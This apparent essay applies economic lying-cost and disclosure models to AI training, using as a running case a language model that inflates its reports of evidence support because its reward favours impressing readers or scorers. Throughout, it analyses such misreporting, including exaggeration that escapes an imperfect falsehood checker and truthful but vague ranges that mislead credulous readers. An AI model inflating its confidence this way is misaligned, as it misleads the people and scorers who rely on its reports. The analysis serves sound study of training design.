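# Lying-cost models and penalties on detected falsehood in AI training

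## Cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and lying at a cost

Strategic communication is the branch of economics that studies what one party can learn from another whose interests differ from its own. A car dealer, for example, knows the car's condition and has a reason to misreport it. How much a buyer can learn from the dealer depends heavily on what a false statement costs the dealer. Most of the literature assumes that this cost is either zero or so high that nobody lies. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, described these assumptions as "two extremes in a continuum of possibilities" and modelled the cases between them. Developers who penalise an AI system in training for false statements are also working between these extremes, since few such penalties are certain enough or heavy enough to rule out falsehood.

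### The sender-receiver game

All the models discussed here have the same basic structure. A sender knows some fact, called the type t, and sends a message about it. A receiver reads the message and takes an action a. Both players' payoffs depend on a and t.

As a running case, take a language model that answers a question and adds a report of how well the evidence supports the answer, from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). The model is the sender and the actual degree of support is t. The reader is the receiver, and a is the weight that the reader gives the answer. The reader does best when the weight matches the support. Training, however, gives the model more reward when the reader comes away impressed, so the model's payoff peaks at some action above t. The distance between the two preferred actions is the bias, b. (A model's "preference" is shorthand here for what its reward favours.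 Nothing depends on whether it wants anything.)

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, with beliefs that fit them, in which neither party gains by changing only its own strategy. If answers with support 0.6 regularly come with the label 0.8, the reader in an equilibrium knows this and interprets 0.8 accordingly. This is a demanding assumption that actual readers may well not meet, but the results below depend heavily on it. Types separate when their messages reveal them, and pool when several types send the same message.

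### When lying is free

In cheap talk, a message does not directly affect the sender's payoff, whether it is true or false. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked what a receiver can learn from such messages. In their best-known example, the sender observes a number t, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and sends a message to the receiver, who then chooses an action a. The receiver's payoff is -(a-t)² and the sender's is -(a-t-b)², so the receiver wants a to equal t, while the sender wants it to equal t+b.

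Precise honesty cannot be an equilibrium here. If the reader believed every number, a model with support t would gain by reporting t+b. If the reader then subtracted b, the model would gain by adding b again. In equilibrium, the model can reveal only which of several intervals t lies in, and the reader acts on the midpoint of that interval.

The intervals cannot be just any intervals. A sender whose type sits exactly on the border between two of them must be indifferent between the two messages, or types close to the border would switch. Call the border t₁ and its neighbouring borders t₀ and t₂. The two messages lead to the actions (t₀+t₁)/2 and (t₁+t₂)/2, and the border type wants t₁+b. It is indifferent only if t₁+b lies halfway between the two actions, and a line of algebra turns this into

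t₂ - t₁ = (t₁ - t₀) + 4b.

Each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it, so claims of high support are coarser than claims of low support. This makes sense because the sender is tempted to make high claims falsely.

The rule also limits how many intervals fit between 0 and 1. With two, the lower one has length 1/2 - 2b, and this shrinks to nothing as b reaches 1/4. From that point on, the upper interval would have to exceed the lower one by 4b, which is at least 1, the length of the whole scale. No border strictly between 0 and 1 can satisfy that, so a single interval is left and the receiver learns nothing at all. A few worked cases, all for the equilibrium with the most intervals:

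| Bias b | Intervals | Borders between them | Receiver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

The last row gives the error of a reader who ignores the report. At b = 0.2, the model can convey only whether an answer is very badly supported (below 0.1). The running case may be worse than any in the table. If reward simply rises with how impressed the reader is, the model does best at a = 1 whatever the truth, which corresponds to a bias of 1 or more. The bias stays small only if the reward also favours accuracy.

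The table shows the best that cheap talk can achieve. There are also equilibria with fewer intervals, including "babbling", in which the message carries no information and the receiver ignores it. Crawford and Sobel show, under conditions that the example meets, that both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals before the sender learns t. In the quadratic case, this is because the sender's average loss equals the receiver's average squared error plus b², so imprecision hurts the sender too. The sender would therefore commit to honesty in advance if it could.

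Cheap-talk theory predicts how much a reader learns, but not whether senders exaggerate or by how much. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, proves that swapping the messages of any cheap-talk equilibrium and adjusting the receiver's interpretation to match gives another equilibrium. Suppose b = 0.1. A model with support 0.5 could say "somewhere above 0.3", which is true. It could also say "exactly 1", provided that every other model above 0.3 says the same and readers know it. Readers would get the same information and take the same actions in both cases. To predict exaggeration, a theory must give words some tie to their ordinary meaning.

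### When lying is impossible

Verifiable disclosure ties the sender's message to the truth by ruling out false statements, though the sender may still keep quiet or speak vaguely. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, had in mind statements that anyone can easily check after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond or the number of oranges in a box, which a seller can back with a warranty. A promise that the product will make the buyer happy does not qualify. In the running case, anyone can check whether a cited document exists. I think the claim that it "strongly supports" the answer is closer to the promise of happiness, or at least somewhere in between.

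The unravelling argument explains why a sender with a weak case can't pass for average by staying silent. Suppose that support takes one of five equally likely values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), that the model can attach proof of the true value or nothing, and that its reward always rises with a.

1. If nobody attaches proof, the reader acts on the average, 0.5. A model with support 1 gains by proving it.
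2. Silence now covers only the four lower values, whose average is 0.375. A model with support 0.75 gains by proving it. (It would have gained in the first round too.)
3. Silence now averages 0.25, so a model with support 0.5 comes forward.
4. Silence now averages 0.125, so a model with support 0.25 comes forward.
5. Only the worst type is left, and the reader takes silence to mean 0.

A reader who can reason through these rounds in advance treats silence as the worst news from the start, so every type above 0 discloses without the rounds having to take place.

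Vague statements don't help the seller either. In Grossman's example, a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller says it holds at least six. The buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. Rational buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what they hear, and the seller expects this and so discloses everything.

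Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who may report or conceal pieces of data but cannot misreport them. The salesman can always disclose his data exactly, so the buyer never rates a product lower than its data justify. A buyer with correct beliefs also cannot overrate products on average. Since no product is underrated, none can be overrated either, and the reports have concealed nothing that mattered. Milgrom excludes one equilibrium, in which the buyer resolves to ignore all reports and the salesman therefore makes only empty ones, by requiring the buyer to act in his own interest after any report he might hear, including a precise one.

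The result depends on strong assumptions. Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". If the buyer couldn't verify this, a silent seller might have nothing to report, and the buyer could no longer infer from the silence that the seller was hiding bad news.

### The ground between

When the sender has a large bias, the reader learns nothing under cheap talk and everything under verifiable disclosure, even though the parties and their interests are the same in both. Sobel makes the difference explicit by writing the disclosure game as ordinary talk with a penalty K for any false statement, where K is large enough that no type ever lies. When K is zero, the game reduces to cheap talk. The usual justification for a large K is legal. Milgrom and Roberts, whom Kartik quotes, wrote of penalties "sufficiently sure and heavy that false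 reporting never pays".

Some penalties deter all lying, but many do not. People often shade their tax returns and CVs, though they don't claim whatever they please. Kartik gives three reasons why lying might have a cost that is not prohibitive. An authority may check some reports afterwards and fine the false ones, as with random tax audits. Falsifying a report may take work, as when a manager spends time manipulating the accounts to show a higher profit. People also seem to dislike lying as such, since many in experiments pass up gains from a lie even when nobody would punish it. His model represents all three with a single lying cost, which has intensity k and grows with the distance between the claim and the truth. It predicts that people will exaggerate, but only to a limited extent.

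A penalty on falsehoods that a checker catches during training is similar to a tax audit penalty. It is uncertain, it comes after the statement, and its effect depends on how often the checker catches falsehoods. The effort of falsifying could also matter for a language model if it has to invent consistent evidence to falsely claim strong support, but this is a different mechanism, and a trainer controls it much less directly.

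### Lying without deceiving

Sobel defines a lie by the accepted meaning of the words, regardless of what the listener concludes from them. A message that means "t is in this set" is true if t is in the set and a lie if it is not. It is the whole truth if the set contains only t.

Deception, by contrast, depends on what the receiver ends up believing. In Sobel's sense, a message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. Formally, message m is deceptive if the beliefs it produces are a mixture of the beliefs that some other message n would produce and beliefs that give the truth zero probability.

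Now suppose models habitually add 0.2 to their reports, and readers know it. A model labels an answer with support 0.5 as 0.7, which is a lie. The reader subtracts 0.2 and correctly believes 0.5, so nobody is deceived. Sellers' inflated claims and glowing letters of recommendation often work this way, and Sobel mentions "puffery" as a name for this.

If a model honestly labels the same answer 0.5, the reader still subtracts the usual 0.2 and believes 0.3. By Sobel's definition the honest label is deceptive, because the label 0.7 was available and would have left the reader with the right belief. The reader's discounting also explains why inflation persists even when everyone sees through it. As Kartik observes, a sender who stopped inflating would only persuade the receiver that the truth was worse than it is. Each sender therefore incurs the lying cost to avoid being underrated.

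The exaggeration is harmless only if the receiver can undo it, which is not always possible on a scale that stops at 1. A model with support 0.9 cannot exaggerate by 0.2. If the model reports 1 for every answer with support of 0.8 or more, the receiver can be right about the support for these answers on average and still be wrong about nearly every one.

Deception can harm even a rational receiver. Sobel discusses an example from Kristof Madarász that is close to a penalty on caught falsehoods. The truth is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The sender earns an amount B for claiming 1 and loses a larger amount P if the claim is false and the receiver audits it. Only the receiver knows the cost of an audit. In equilibrium the sender always claims 1 when that is true and sometimes when it is false. The receiver audits such claims when the audit cost is low and otherwise forms an estimate between one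 half and 1. The receiver knows exactly how often senders lie, but an unaudited lie still moves the estimate away from the truth. In Sobel's terms, such a lie is deceptive, and it harms the receiver.

### Who is who in training

Applying this to language model training requires identifying the sender and the receiver. The sender is the policy (the model's rule from inputs to outputs), which training adjusts, and its payoff is the reward. The receiver could be either the person who acts on the report after release or whoever scores the answer during training. The scorer may be a human rater or a reward model, a second network that imitates raters' scores. The reader and the scorer may discount claims differently. If the scorer takes a label of 0.9 at face value, inflating the label raises the reward in training, even if a shrewder reader would later discount it.

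The trainer subtracts a penalty F from the reward when a checker flags a statement as false. If the checker catches a share p of false statements, a false statement lowers the reward by pF on average. Whether this average penalty is a lying cost in Kartik's sense depends on how it changes with the size of the falsehood.

Sobel defines a lie by what the sender believes, but notes that anyone enforcing a rule against lying would want an objective standard. Such a standard is harder to apply to reports of degree, and Sobel is unsure whether a wrong probability counts as a lie at all. A forecaster who announces a 5% chance of rain when their expert information puts it at 95% seems to be lying, but an outsider may have no way to document what the forecaster knew. Reports of how well an answer is supported raise the same problem, unless the trainer has some record of the support to compare them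 with. Assuming for now that the trainer has such a record and a checker that uses it correctly, the remaining questions are how far a sender who bears a lying cost will inflate its reports and how much a reader can still learn from them.

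## How a lying cost yields bounded exaggeration

Kartik adds a lying cost to the cheap-talk game by subtracting it from the sender's payoff. Every message has a literal meaning of the form "my type is r". A sender of type t receives its payoff from the receiver's action minus kC(r, t), where C is lowest when the claim is true and rises ever more steeply as r moves away from t. This convexity means that the second step of an exaggeration adds more to the lying cost than the first. Kartik calls it a substantive assumption, and most of what follows depends on it.

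With the quadratic payoffs from the cheap-talk example and a quadratic lying cost, the sender's payoff is

-(a - t - b)² - k(r - t)².

(Kartik's text puts a minus sign on the cost in this example, which must be a slip because the model already subtracts the cost.) In the running case, a language model that gives an answer with support 0.5 a label of 0.7 loses 0.04k of reward. If it labels the answer 0.9, the exaggeration doubles and the loss quadruples to 0.16k.

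### Why honest labels don't survive

If readers took every label at face value, a model that added a small amount x to an honest label would gain 2bx - (1+k)x². For a small enough x this is positive however large k is, because x² shrinks faster than x. With b = 0.25 and k = 100, for example, adding 0.001 still produces a gain. A quadratic cost can deter large lies but is too small to deter tiny ones, so it can't make everyone honest.

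In equilibrium, readers discount the inflation, as with the labels habitually raised by 0.2, so an honest label would only make them underrate the answer. Let ρ(t) denote the label that a model with support t gives. If models with different support always give different labels, a reader can infer t from the label and act on t itself.

How much must the model inflate? In equilibrium no type can gain by borrowing the label of another. If a model with support t used the label that belongs to support s, the reader would act on s, and the model's payoff would be

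-(s - t - b)² - k(ρ(s) - t)².

This has to be highest at s = t. Now raise s slightly above t. The first term improves at the rate 2b, because the reader's action moves towards the one that the model wants. The second term worsens at the rate 2k(ρ(t) - t)ρ'(t), because the label moves further from the truth. At the best choice the two rates are equal, so

ρ'(t) = b / (k(ρ(t) - t)).

The left side is the rate at which labels must rise with support. The numerator on the right is the incentive to pass for a higher level of support, and the denominator is the marginal lying cost of raising a label already inflated by ρ(t) - t. When inflation is small, raising the label further adds little lying cost, so labels must be far apart to stop a model from using the label for slightly higher support. As inflation grows, the marginal lying cost rises and smaller gaps between labels are enough.

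The lowest type doesn't inflate at all. Readers who can identify it will treat it as the worst type whatever it says, so a lie would cost it something and bring nothing. (Other starting points can also satisfy the equation, but this one makes separation as cheap as possible, and it is the usual choice in signalling models.) From there inflation rises. Writing v for ρ(t) - t, the condition becomes

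v' = b/(kv) - 1,

which is positive while v is below b/k and falls towards zero as v approaches b/k. Inflation therefore climbs towards b/k and never gets there. At b/k, a label that rose exactly in step with support would make the cost of passing for a slightly better answer equal to the gain, and labels would have no reason to climb any faster than the truth.

The equation has an exact solution, which is easiest to use from the reader's side. A reader who sees the label r should subtract

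(b/k)(1 - e^(-kr/b)).

The discount is close to zero for labels near 0 and close to b/k for high ones. It does not depend on how common each type is, so a reader needs to know the model's bias and lying cost, but not what share of answers have strong support, at least as long as types separate.

### Running out of higher claims

On a scale that stops at 1, this pattern can't continue to the top. Every separating type above the lowest must claim more than the truth, and a type of 1 has nothing higher to claim. The labels reach 1 too early, at the type

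1 - (b/k)(1 - e^(-k/b)),

which is below 1 for any positive b and k. With b = 0.25 and k = 1 it is about 0.75, so no answer with support above 0.75 could have a label to itself. Kartik proves more generally that no equilibrium in which claims rise with type can separate all the types, however heavy the lying cost. When honesty is the cheapest course for every type, the result also covers equilibria in which claims don't rise with type.

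Full separation fails because the scale leaves the highest types too little room to exaggerate. Kartik notes that it can become possible, for a large enough k, if the claim with the lowest lying cost for the highest type is below the top of the scale. In the running case, if support never exceeded 0.7 while labels ran to 1, a model with a b/k of 0.25 could inflate every label as the equation requires and stay below 1. Relabelling the scale creates this room only if the lying cost treats the new top as an overstatement even for the best answers. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) leave messages unbounded in *Truth and Deception* for the same reason, because with a bound the highest types may have no separating messages.

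### Where separation stops

Kartik therefore studies equilibria in which low types separate and high types pool. Types below some cutoff c follow the inflated rule ρ(t), and all types above it claim 1. With a single pool and evenly spread types, the receiver responds to a claim of 1 with the midpoint of the pool, (1+c)/2.

A type exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between its own label and the top one. If it strictly preferred the top, types just below it would move up too, and if it strictly preferred its own label, types just above would come down. Its own label brings the action t, which falls short of what it wants by b, and costs k(ρ(t) - t)². The label 1 brings the better action (1+t)/2 but costs k(1 - t)². The cutoff solves

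b² - ((1-t)/2 - b)² = k[(1-t)² - (ρ(t)-t)²],

with the gain from a better reception on the left and the extra lying cost on the right. For b = 1/4 the left side reduces to t(1-t)/4. At k = 1 the two sides meet at a cutoff of about 0.66, where the gain and the extra cost are both about 0.056. Separation stops well before 0.75, the point where the labels would run out, because the step up to 1 puts a model in better company than its own.

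The following table shows this case with b = 1/4 and k = 1. The numbers in this table and the next were calculated from Kartik's equations and do not appear in his paper.

| True support | Label | Inflation | Weight the reader gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
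| 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |

Up to the cutoff, nearly all labels are false, but readers can still infer the true support exactly. Above it, they can't tell a support of 0.7 from a support of 1, and they act on 0.83 in both cases. The bound of b/k, here 0.25, applies only to the separating types. A model just above the cutoff inflates by 0.34, more than any separating type. A test of the theory based on inflation above b/k would therefore have to exclude the top label.

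We now vary the lying cost and keep the bias at 1/4. Cheap talk conveys nothing at this bias, so the baseline error is 1/12, or about 0.083.

| k | Limit b/k | Cutoff | Weight given to the label 1 | Reader's average squared error | Sender's average lying cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.0033 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.00008 | 0.015 |

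All of the reader's error comes from the pool and equals w³/12 for a pool of width w, so the error falls much faster than the width. At k = 1, about a third of answers still carry the same label, but the reader's error is only about 4% of what it would be with cheap talk. Kartik proves that whenever the cutoff is above zero, it rises with k, and that a higher lying cost lowers the inflated label of every separating type above the lowest.

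A positive lying cost doesn't guarantee that any type separates. If all other types claim 1, the lowest type can also claim 1, be treated as 1/2 and incur a lying cost of k, or it can admit to being 0 and incur none. Claiming 1 is at least as good for it when b is at least k + 1/4, and Kartik shows that an equilibrium in which all types claim 1 exists in exactly those cases. The reader then learns nothing, and the sender's lying cost averages k/3.

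A penalty that looks effective against a slightly biased model can do almost nothing against one trained on a strongly lopsided reward, and in the running case the bias may well be 1 or more. With b = 1, any k up to 0.75 produces uniform labels of 1. At k = 1 the cutoff is only about 0.09, compared with 0.66 when b was 1/4, and k has to reach 4 before the cutoff rises to about 0.62.

When the bias is below 1/4 and the lying cost is low, the top of the scale may contain several pools. Every model in these pools claims 1 and has its lying cost set by the same rule, but the models can word the claim differently ("full support" or "full support, beyond any doubt") without changing that cost. The wordings therefore serve as cheap talk within the top claim, and each pool is 4b wider than the one below it, as in Crawford and Sobel's example. Kartik's general model gives every claim many possible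 wordings partly to allow this. A single-pool equilibrium exists whenever b or k is at least 1/4.

Kartik also uses the example to reconsider a result by the economist Wouter Dessein, who compared asking a biased expert for advice with handing the decision over to the expert. With these payoffs, handing over the decision is better for the receiver than cheap talk whenever cheap talk could be informative. It leaves a squared error of b², because the expert always chooses t + b. A moderate lying cost reverses this ranking. When b = 0.1, cheap talk leaves an average squared error of 0.031 and handing over the decision leaves 0.01, but talk with a lying cost of k = 0.25 leaves about 0.0045 (again calculated from Kartik's equations). Kartik proves that communication is better for the receiver when k is at least 1/4 and b is below 3/16, and his numerical work extends this to every positive bias.

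### Why the pool sits at the top

Many other equilibria would be possible if receivers could believe anything after a message that nobody sends. Suppose all types between 0.3 and 0.5 claimed 0.6. This pool could be an equilibrium if receivers took any claim slightly above 0.6 as a sign of very weak support. That belief is allowed because nobody makes such a claim, so nothing contradicts it, but it isn't very plausible.

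Kartik excludes beliefs like this with monotonic D1, a criterion from Bernheim and Severinov's *Bequests as Signals* (2003). Under the older D1 criterion of Cho and Kreps, the receiver does not attribute an unexpected message to one type if another type would want to send it under a strictly larger set of responses. The monotonic version applies this test only to responses in which a higher claim never earns a lower action. It also requires higher types to make claims at least as high as lower types do.

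In the pool at 0.6, the type with the most to gain from claiming slightly more is the best one, 0.5, so the test requires the reader to attribute a slightly higher claim to that type. A model with support just under 0.5 would then leave the pool, because raising its label slightly moves the reader's action from 0.4 to 0.5 at almost no extra lying cost. The same argument rules out any pool below the top of the scale, but not a pool at 1, where no higher claim exists. Kartik proves that in every equilibrium that passes the test, low types separate and high types pool at 1, except perhaps for what the cutoff type does, and that at least one equilibrium of this form always passes. With a bias of 1/4 or more, all of these equilibria have the same cutoff, so the prediction is unique.

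At b = 1/4 and k = 1, the predicted labels have a gap between about 0.90 and 1, because the highest separating type (the cutoff type) claims about 0.90 and every type above it claims 1. A reader who did see 0.95 would attribute it to the cutoff type and act on 0.66. An honest model with support 0.95 would therefore do better to claim 1, since the reader would then act on 0.83.

I don't expect such a clean gap in practice, because it depends on the receiver knowing exactly which label each type would count as honest. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, drops this assumption. Each sender is penalized for departing from a private reference point, such as an internal score, that the receiver can't observe. Which reports carry a small penalty therefore varies among senders with the same t. In the equilibria he studies, where the receiver's response changes continuously with the report, their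 reports fill the interior of the scale and leave no gaps between the claims in use, though some pooling can remain at the ends.

### A scale without a top

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study the same conflict when types have no upper limit, as with a forecast of a share price. The highest type was the only obstacle to full separation, and here there is no highest type. They show that, under fairly general conditions, any positive lying cost allows an equilibrium in which every type reveals itself. If k is tiny, the claims are enormous, but once a lie is large enough, exaggerating further costs too much for a sender to imitate the type above.

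With quadratic payoffs and types from 0 upwards, their solution is the separating rule already derived. Inflation starts at 0, increases with type and approaches b/k. A high type t therefore claims very nearly t + b/k, and a sophisticated receiver can closely estimate t by subtracting b/k.

The bounded case becomes more like the unbounded one as the scale gets longer because, as Kartik and colleagues point out, the pool at the top takes up a vanishing share of the scale. With b = 1/4 and k = 1, for instance, the pool is about a third of a unit wide whether the scale runs to 1 or to 10, so it covers about a third of all types on the short scale and about 3% on the long one. This share depends on how large the exaggeration is relative to the range of possible truths. A label from 0 to 1 is therefore a poor format for a strongly biased sender, while a count of the independent sources backing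 an answer, for example, would have far more room.

### Who believes the inflated claims, and who pays for them

Readers who know the equilibrium are wrong only about types in a pool, and even there they are right on average. A credulous reader, who takes labels literally, is wrong about nearly everything except the very worst and very best answers. In the worked case with k = 1, such a reader gives an answer with support 0.6 a weight of 0.84. The lying cost limits this error, but the same equilibrium that informs the sophisticated reader misleads the credulous one. (This assumes that credulous readers are too few or too unimportant to change what the model does.)

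If the sender does care about credulous readers, their presence can work like a lying cost even when lying has no direct cost. A sender with a moderate bias wants its audience to overestimate t by exactly b. Very inflated claims would push credulous readers past that point, so the sender holds back. Kartik and colleagues model a sender that cares about the average response of an audience in which a share q is credulous. On an unbounded scale, this sender inflates every claim by b/q.

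Suppose that b = 0.1 and a quarter of the readers are credulous. The sender inflates by 0.4. Three quarters of the readers correct for this and the rest overrate the truth by 0.4, so the average response is 0.1 too high, as the sender wanted. If only one reader in ten were credulous, the sender would inflate by 1.0 and still get its preferred average. Making most of the audience more sceptical therefore leaves each remaining credulous reader worse off. In this setting a firm with a conflict of interest has no reason of its own to remove it, and the paper suggests this as a rationale for rules that separate stock research from investment banking. Such rules would protect naive investors without affecting sophisticated ones, who can decode the recommendations anyway.

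The sender does less well when it faces one reader who may or may not be credulous. The quadratic case has an equilibrium in which the sender again inflates by b/q, but the reader's response now never equals the average. A sophisticated reader responds lower than the sender wants, and a credulous one responds higher. With b = 0.1 and a one-in-four chance that the reader is credulous, the sender's expected loss is 0.03, three times what it would lose if the reader knew the truth.

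Credulous readers restrain a sender only if an exaggerated claim could push their action higher than the sender wants. When the bias is so large that even the worst type wants the highest possible action, a credulous reader who believes a claim of 1 responds exactly as the sender wants. In Kartik's bounded model, every type then prefers the top claim, so they all pool there. A language model rewarded only for impressing its readers is in this position, so having some gullible readers would not stop it from inflating its labels.

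The sender bears the lying cost. A sophisticated reader learns as much about a separating type as an honest report would have revealed, but the sender incurs a cost of k(ρ(t) - t)². Kartik compares this with Michael Spence's account of education as a signal, in which workers pay for schooling that adds nothing to their skills because employers would think less of them without it. No separating type incurs a lying cost above b²/k, so raising k can reduce the cost incurred. In the worked case, the average lying cost falls from 0.044 at k = 0.25 to 0.015 at k = 4, because the squared exaggeration shrinks faster than k grows.

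The sender even does better than under cheap talk in this case. It dislikes the reader's uncertainty as much as the reader does, and in uninformative cheap talk with b = 1/4 its average loss is 0.146. With a lying cost, the average loss, including the cost itself, is 0.139 at k = 0.25, 0.108 at k = 1 and 0.077 at k = 4. Bertomeu and Cheynel reach a related result in a different model, where the sender also bears a cost for inducing wrong beliefs. If that second cost is moderate, the sender prefers a higher lying cost because it reduces the bias that would otherwise incur the second cost. A lying cost doesn't always help the sender, though. With b = 1 and k = 0.5, every model claims 1 and the reader learns nothing, so the sender has the same uninformative outcome as under cheap talk and also bears an average lying cost of 0.17.

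## From free lies to impossible lies: the limits, silence and vague claims

Kartik meant his model to span cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, so it should reproduce cheap talk as k becomes very small and verifiable disclosure as k becomes very large. The following table shows the running case with b = 1/4 over a wider range of lying costs. Its numbers, like most in the worked examples below, are calculated from the published equations and do not appear in the papers.

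| k | Share of answers labelled 1 | Average inflation | Reader's error, relative to cheap talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.49 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 0.44 | 67% |
| 1 | 34% | 0.19 | 4% |
| 16 | 2.5% | 0.015 | 0.002% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 0.0025 | below 0.00001% |

### The two limits

When k is tiny, separating types need labels so far apart that they reach the top of the scale almost at once. With b = 1/4, the cutoff is about 4k/3 for small k, so it shrinks to zero with k. Average inflation then approaches 1/2, its value when every answer carries the label 1 and the reader learns nothing.

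At a lower bias, cheap talk conveys some information. Kartik shows that for small enough k there is generally an equilibrium in which no type separates and types divide exactly as they do under cheap talk. With b = 0.1, this happens when k is 0.0075 or less. Every model then reports full support, but models with support below 0.3 word the report differently from those above it. Someone who recorded only the numbers would wrongly conclude that the reports carried no information. An earlier version of the model, in Kartik's *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2004), makes the division between wording and number explicit by giving the sender one channel for free talk and another in which misreporting lowers the sender's payoff.

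A negligible lying cost also helps to predict which cheap-talk equilibrium will occur. Babbling is an equilibrium at b = 0.1 if lying is free, but Kartik's equilibria don't converge to it as k approaches 0. In babbling the reader acts on 0.5, while a model with support 0 does best if the reader acts on 0.1. That model would do better if the reader treated it as the worst type, and it can bring this about with an honest label of 0, which carries no lying cost. Babbling therefore violates the condition that Ying Chen, Kartik and Joel Sobel named "No Incentive to Separate". In the example with evenly spread types, only the cheap-talk equilibrium with the most intervals remains when k is small enough.

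When k is large, labels must stay close to the truth in every equilibrium, including implausible ones. An honest label incurs no lying cost, and the reader's action always lies between 0 and 1, so with b = 1/4 no lie can improve the sender's payoff from that action by more than 1.5. The lying cost k(r - t)² therefore can't exceed 1.5. At k = 100, this keeps every label within about 0.12 of the truth, and the bound tightens as k grows. Inflation is much smaller in the equilibria with a pool at the top.

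Yet some pooling remains at every finite lying cost k. For large k, the pool is about 1.6b/k wide, so multiplying the lying cost by ten makes the pool about a tenth as wide.

The smooth return to cheap talk as k falls depends on the scale having a top. If support still runs from 0 to 1 but the model may write any number as its label, every type gets a different label at any positive k. At k = 0.01 and b = 1/4, an answer with full support gets the label 7.4, and a reader who knows the equilibrium can decode it. As k falls further, the labels grow without limit, while the lying cost of type t approaches 2bt instead of zero. At exactly k = 0, the message is cheap talk again and conveys nothing. Bertomeu finds the same jump at zero when each sender's reference point is private. Very inflated reports put types so far apart that the noise in the reference points hardly matters.

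A trainer should not count on this in practice, because the reader has to know k accurately to decode such large labels. A reader who thinks k is twice its true value will infer roughly twice the true support. The sender also does badly, with an average loss that approaches 0.31 as k falls in the example with b = 1/4, compared with 0.146 when the reader learns nothing.

### Silence at no cost

Under verifiable disclosure the sender can also stay silent, so making lies very costly does not quite reproduce it. Kartik therefore adds silence to the model and gives it the same cost as an honest label. He assumes that every type wants to be taken for the highest type, which in the running example means a bias of at least 1.

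Silence does not make full separation possible. If silence revealed some type above 0, all lower types would imitate it without penalty, so only the lowest type could use it. The other types would still have to separate by inflating their labels, and they would again run out of labels at the top of the scale.

The earlier equilibrium survives if the reader treats silence as a sign of type 0. An honest label then costs the same as silence and never leads to a lower action, so no type has a reason to keep quiet. Free silence thus leaves both limits in place, and as k grows the outcome becomes that of the unravelling argument. (A model that abstains because it doesn't know the answer is a different case, since every sender here knows its type.)

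For any k, there is also an equilibrium in which all types stay silent and the reader acts on 0.5 whatever anyone reports. With b = 1 and k = 4, however, the reader would need an odd belief to keep acting on 0.5 after a claim of 1. A model with support 0 would incur a penalty of 4 for claiming 1, and would gain only 0.25 even if the reader believed it completely. Only models with support above about 0.55 could benefit from the claim. A reader who works this out will act on at least 0.55 after seeing it, so a model with support 1, which can make the claim truthfully and without penalty, will do so, and the silent equilibrium breaks down. This argument is weaker when k is small, because many types with low support could also gain from a claim that the reader believed. Kartik then relies on the D1 criterion, which again attributes the claim to the highest type.

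The result also requires that honesty cost no more than silence. If even a true label took some effort, models with weak support might say nothing. Kartik sets this case aside but notes that with infinite k it resembles existing models of costly disclosure.

### The cost of a vague claim

Most real statements fall between silence and an exact number. "The evidence is fairly strong" covers a range, so a theory of lying costs needs a way to measure how false such a statement is. Kartik lets the sender claim that its type lies in some set X. If the type is in X, the claim is true and has no lying cost. If it isn't, one natural choice is to assign the same cost as claiming the point of X nearest to the truth. For a model with support 0.4, "between 0.3 and 0.9" then has no lying cost, and "between 0.6 and 1" has the same cost as "0.6".

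This seems to encourage vague claims, but whether vagueness helps the sender depends on the reader. Kartik's sceptical reader treats any set as if the sender had claimed its lowest point, then discounts for inflation as usual. The table shows what a model with support 0.4 can achieve against this reader when b = 1 and k = 4.

| Report | Lying cost | Reader's action | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
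| 0.63 (the equilibrium label) | 0.21 | 0.40 | -1.21 |
| 0.4 (the honest label) | 0 | 0.20 | -1.44 |
| "between 0.4 and 1" | 0 | 0.20 | -1.44 |
| "between 0.63 and 1" | 0.21 | 0.40 | -1.21 |
| "between 0.3 and 0.9" | 0 | 0.13 | -1.62 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | -1.96 |

No vague claim does better than the inflated label. A claim whose range of values starts at or below the truth incurs no penalty, but the sceptical reader gives it no more credit than an honest label. A claim whose range starts above the truth incurs the same penalty and has the same effect as a precise lie stating the lowest value in that range.

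Kartik rejects the simpler rule of treating every vague claim as coming from type 0, because it becomes absurd when lying is very costly. Type 0 would incur a lying cost of 0.64k by claiming "between 0.8 and 1", so when k is large the reader has good reason to think another type sent the claim. Reading it as "0.8" avoids this problem and matches the beliefs in the disclosure game as k grows.

If the reader is not a sceptic but takes the midpoint of any range, the model with support 0.4 can report "between 0.4 and 1". The reader then acts on 0.7, and the model's payoff rises to -0.49 without a false statement. Raising k doesn't help, because even when k is high enough to stop all lying, every model can truthfully report a range from its own support up to 1. The reader then overrates an answer with support t by (1 - t)/2, which gives an average squared error of 1/12, the same as if the reader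 ignored the reports. A sceptic would recover t exactly from the same reports. A trainer who penalises only statements that are false on every reading therefore needs sceptical readers for the penalty to be useful.

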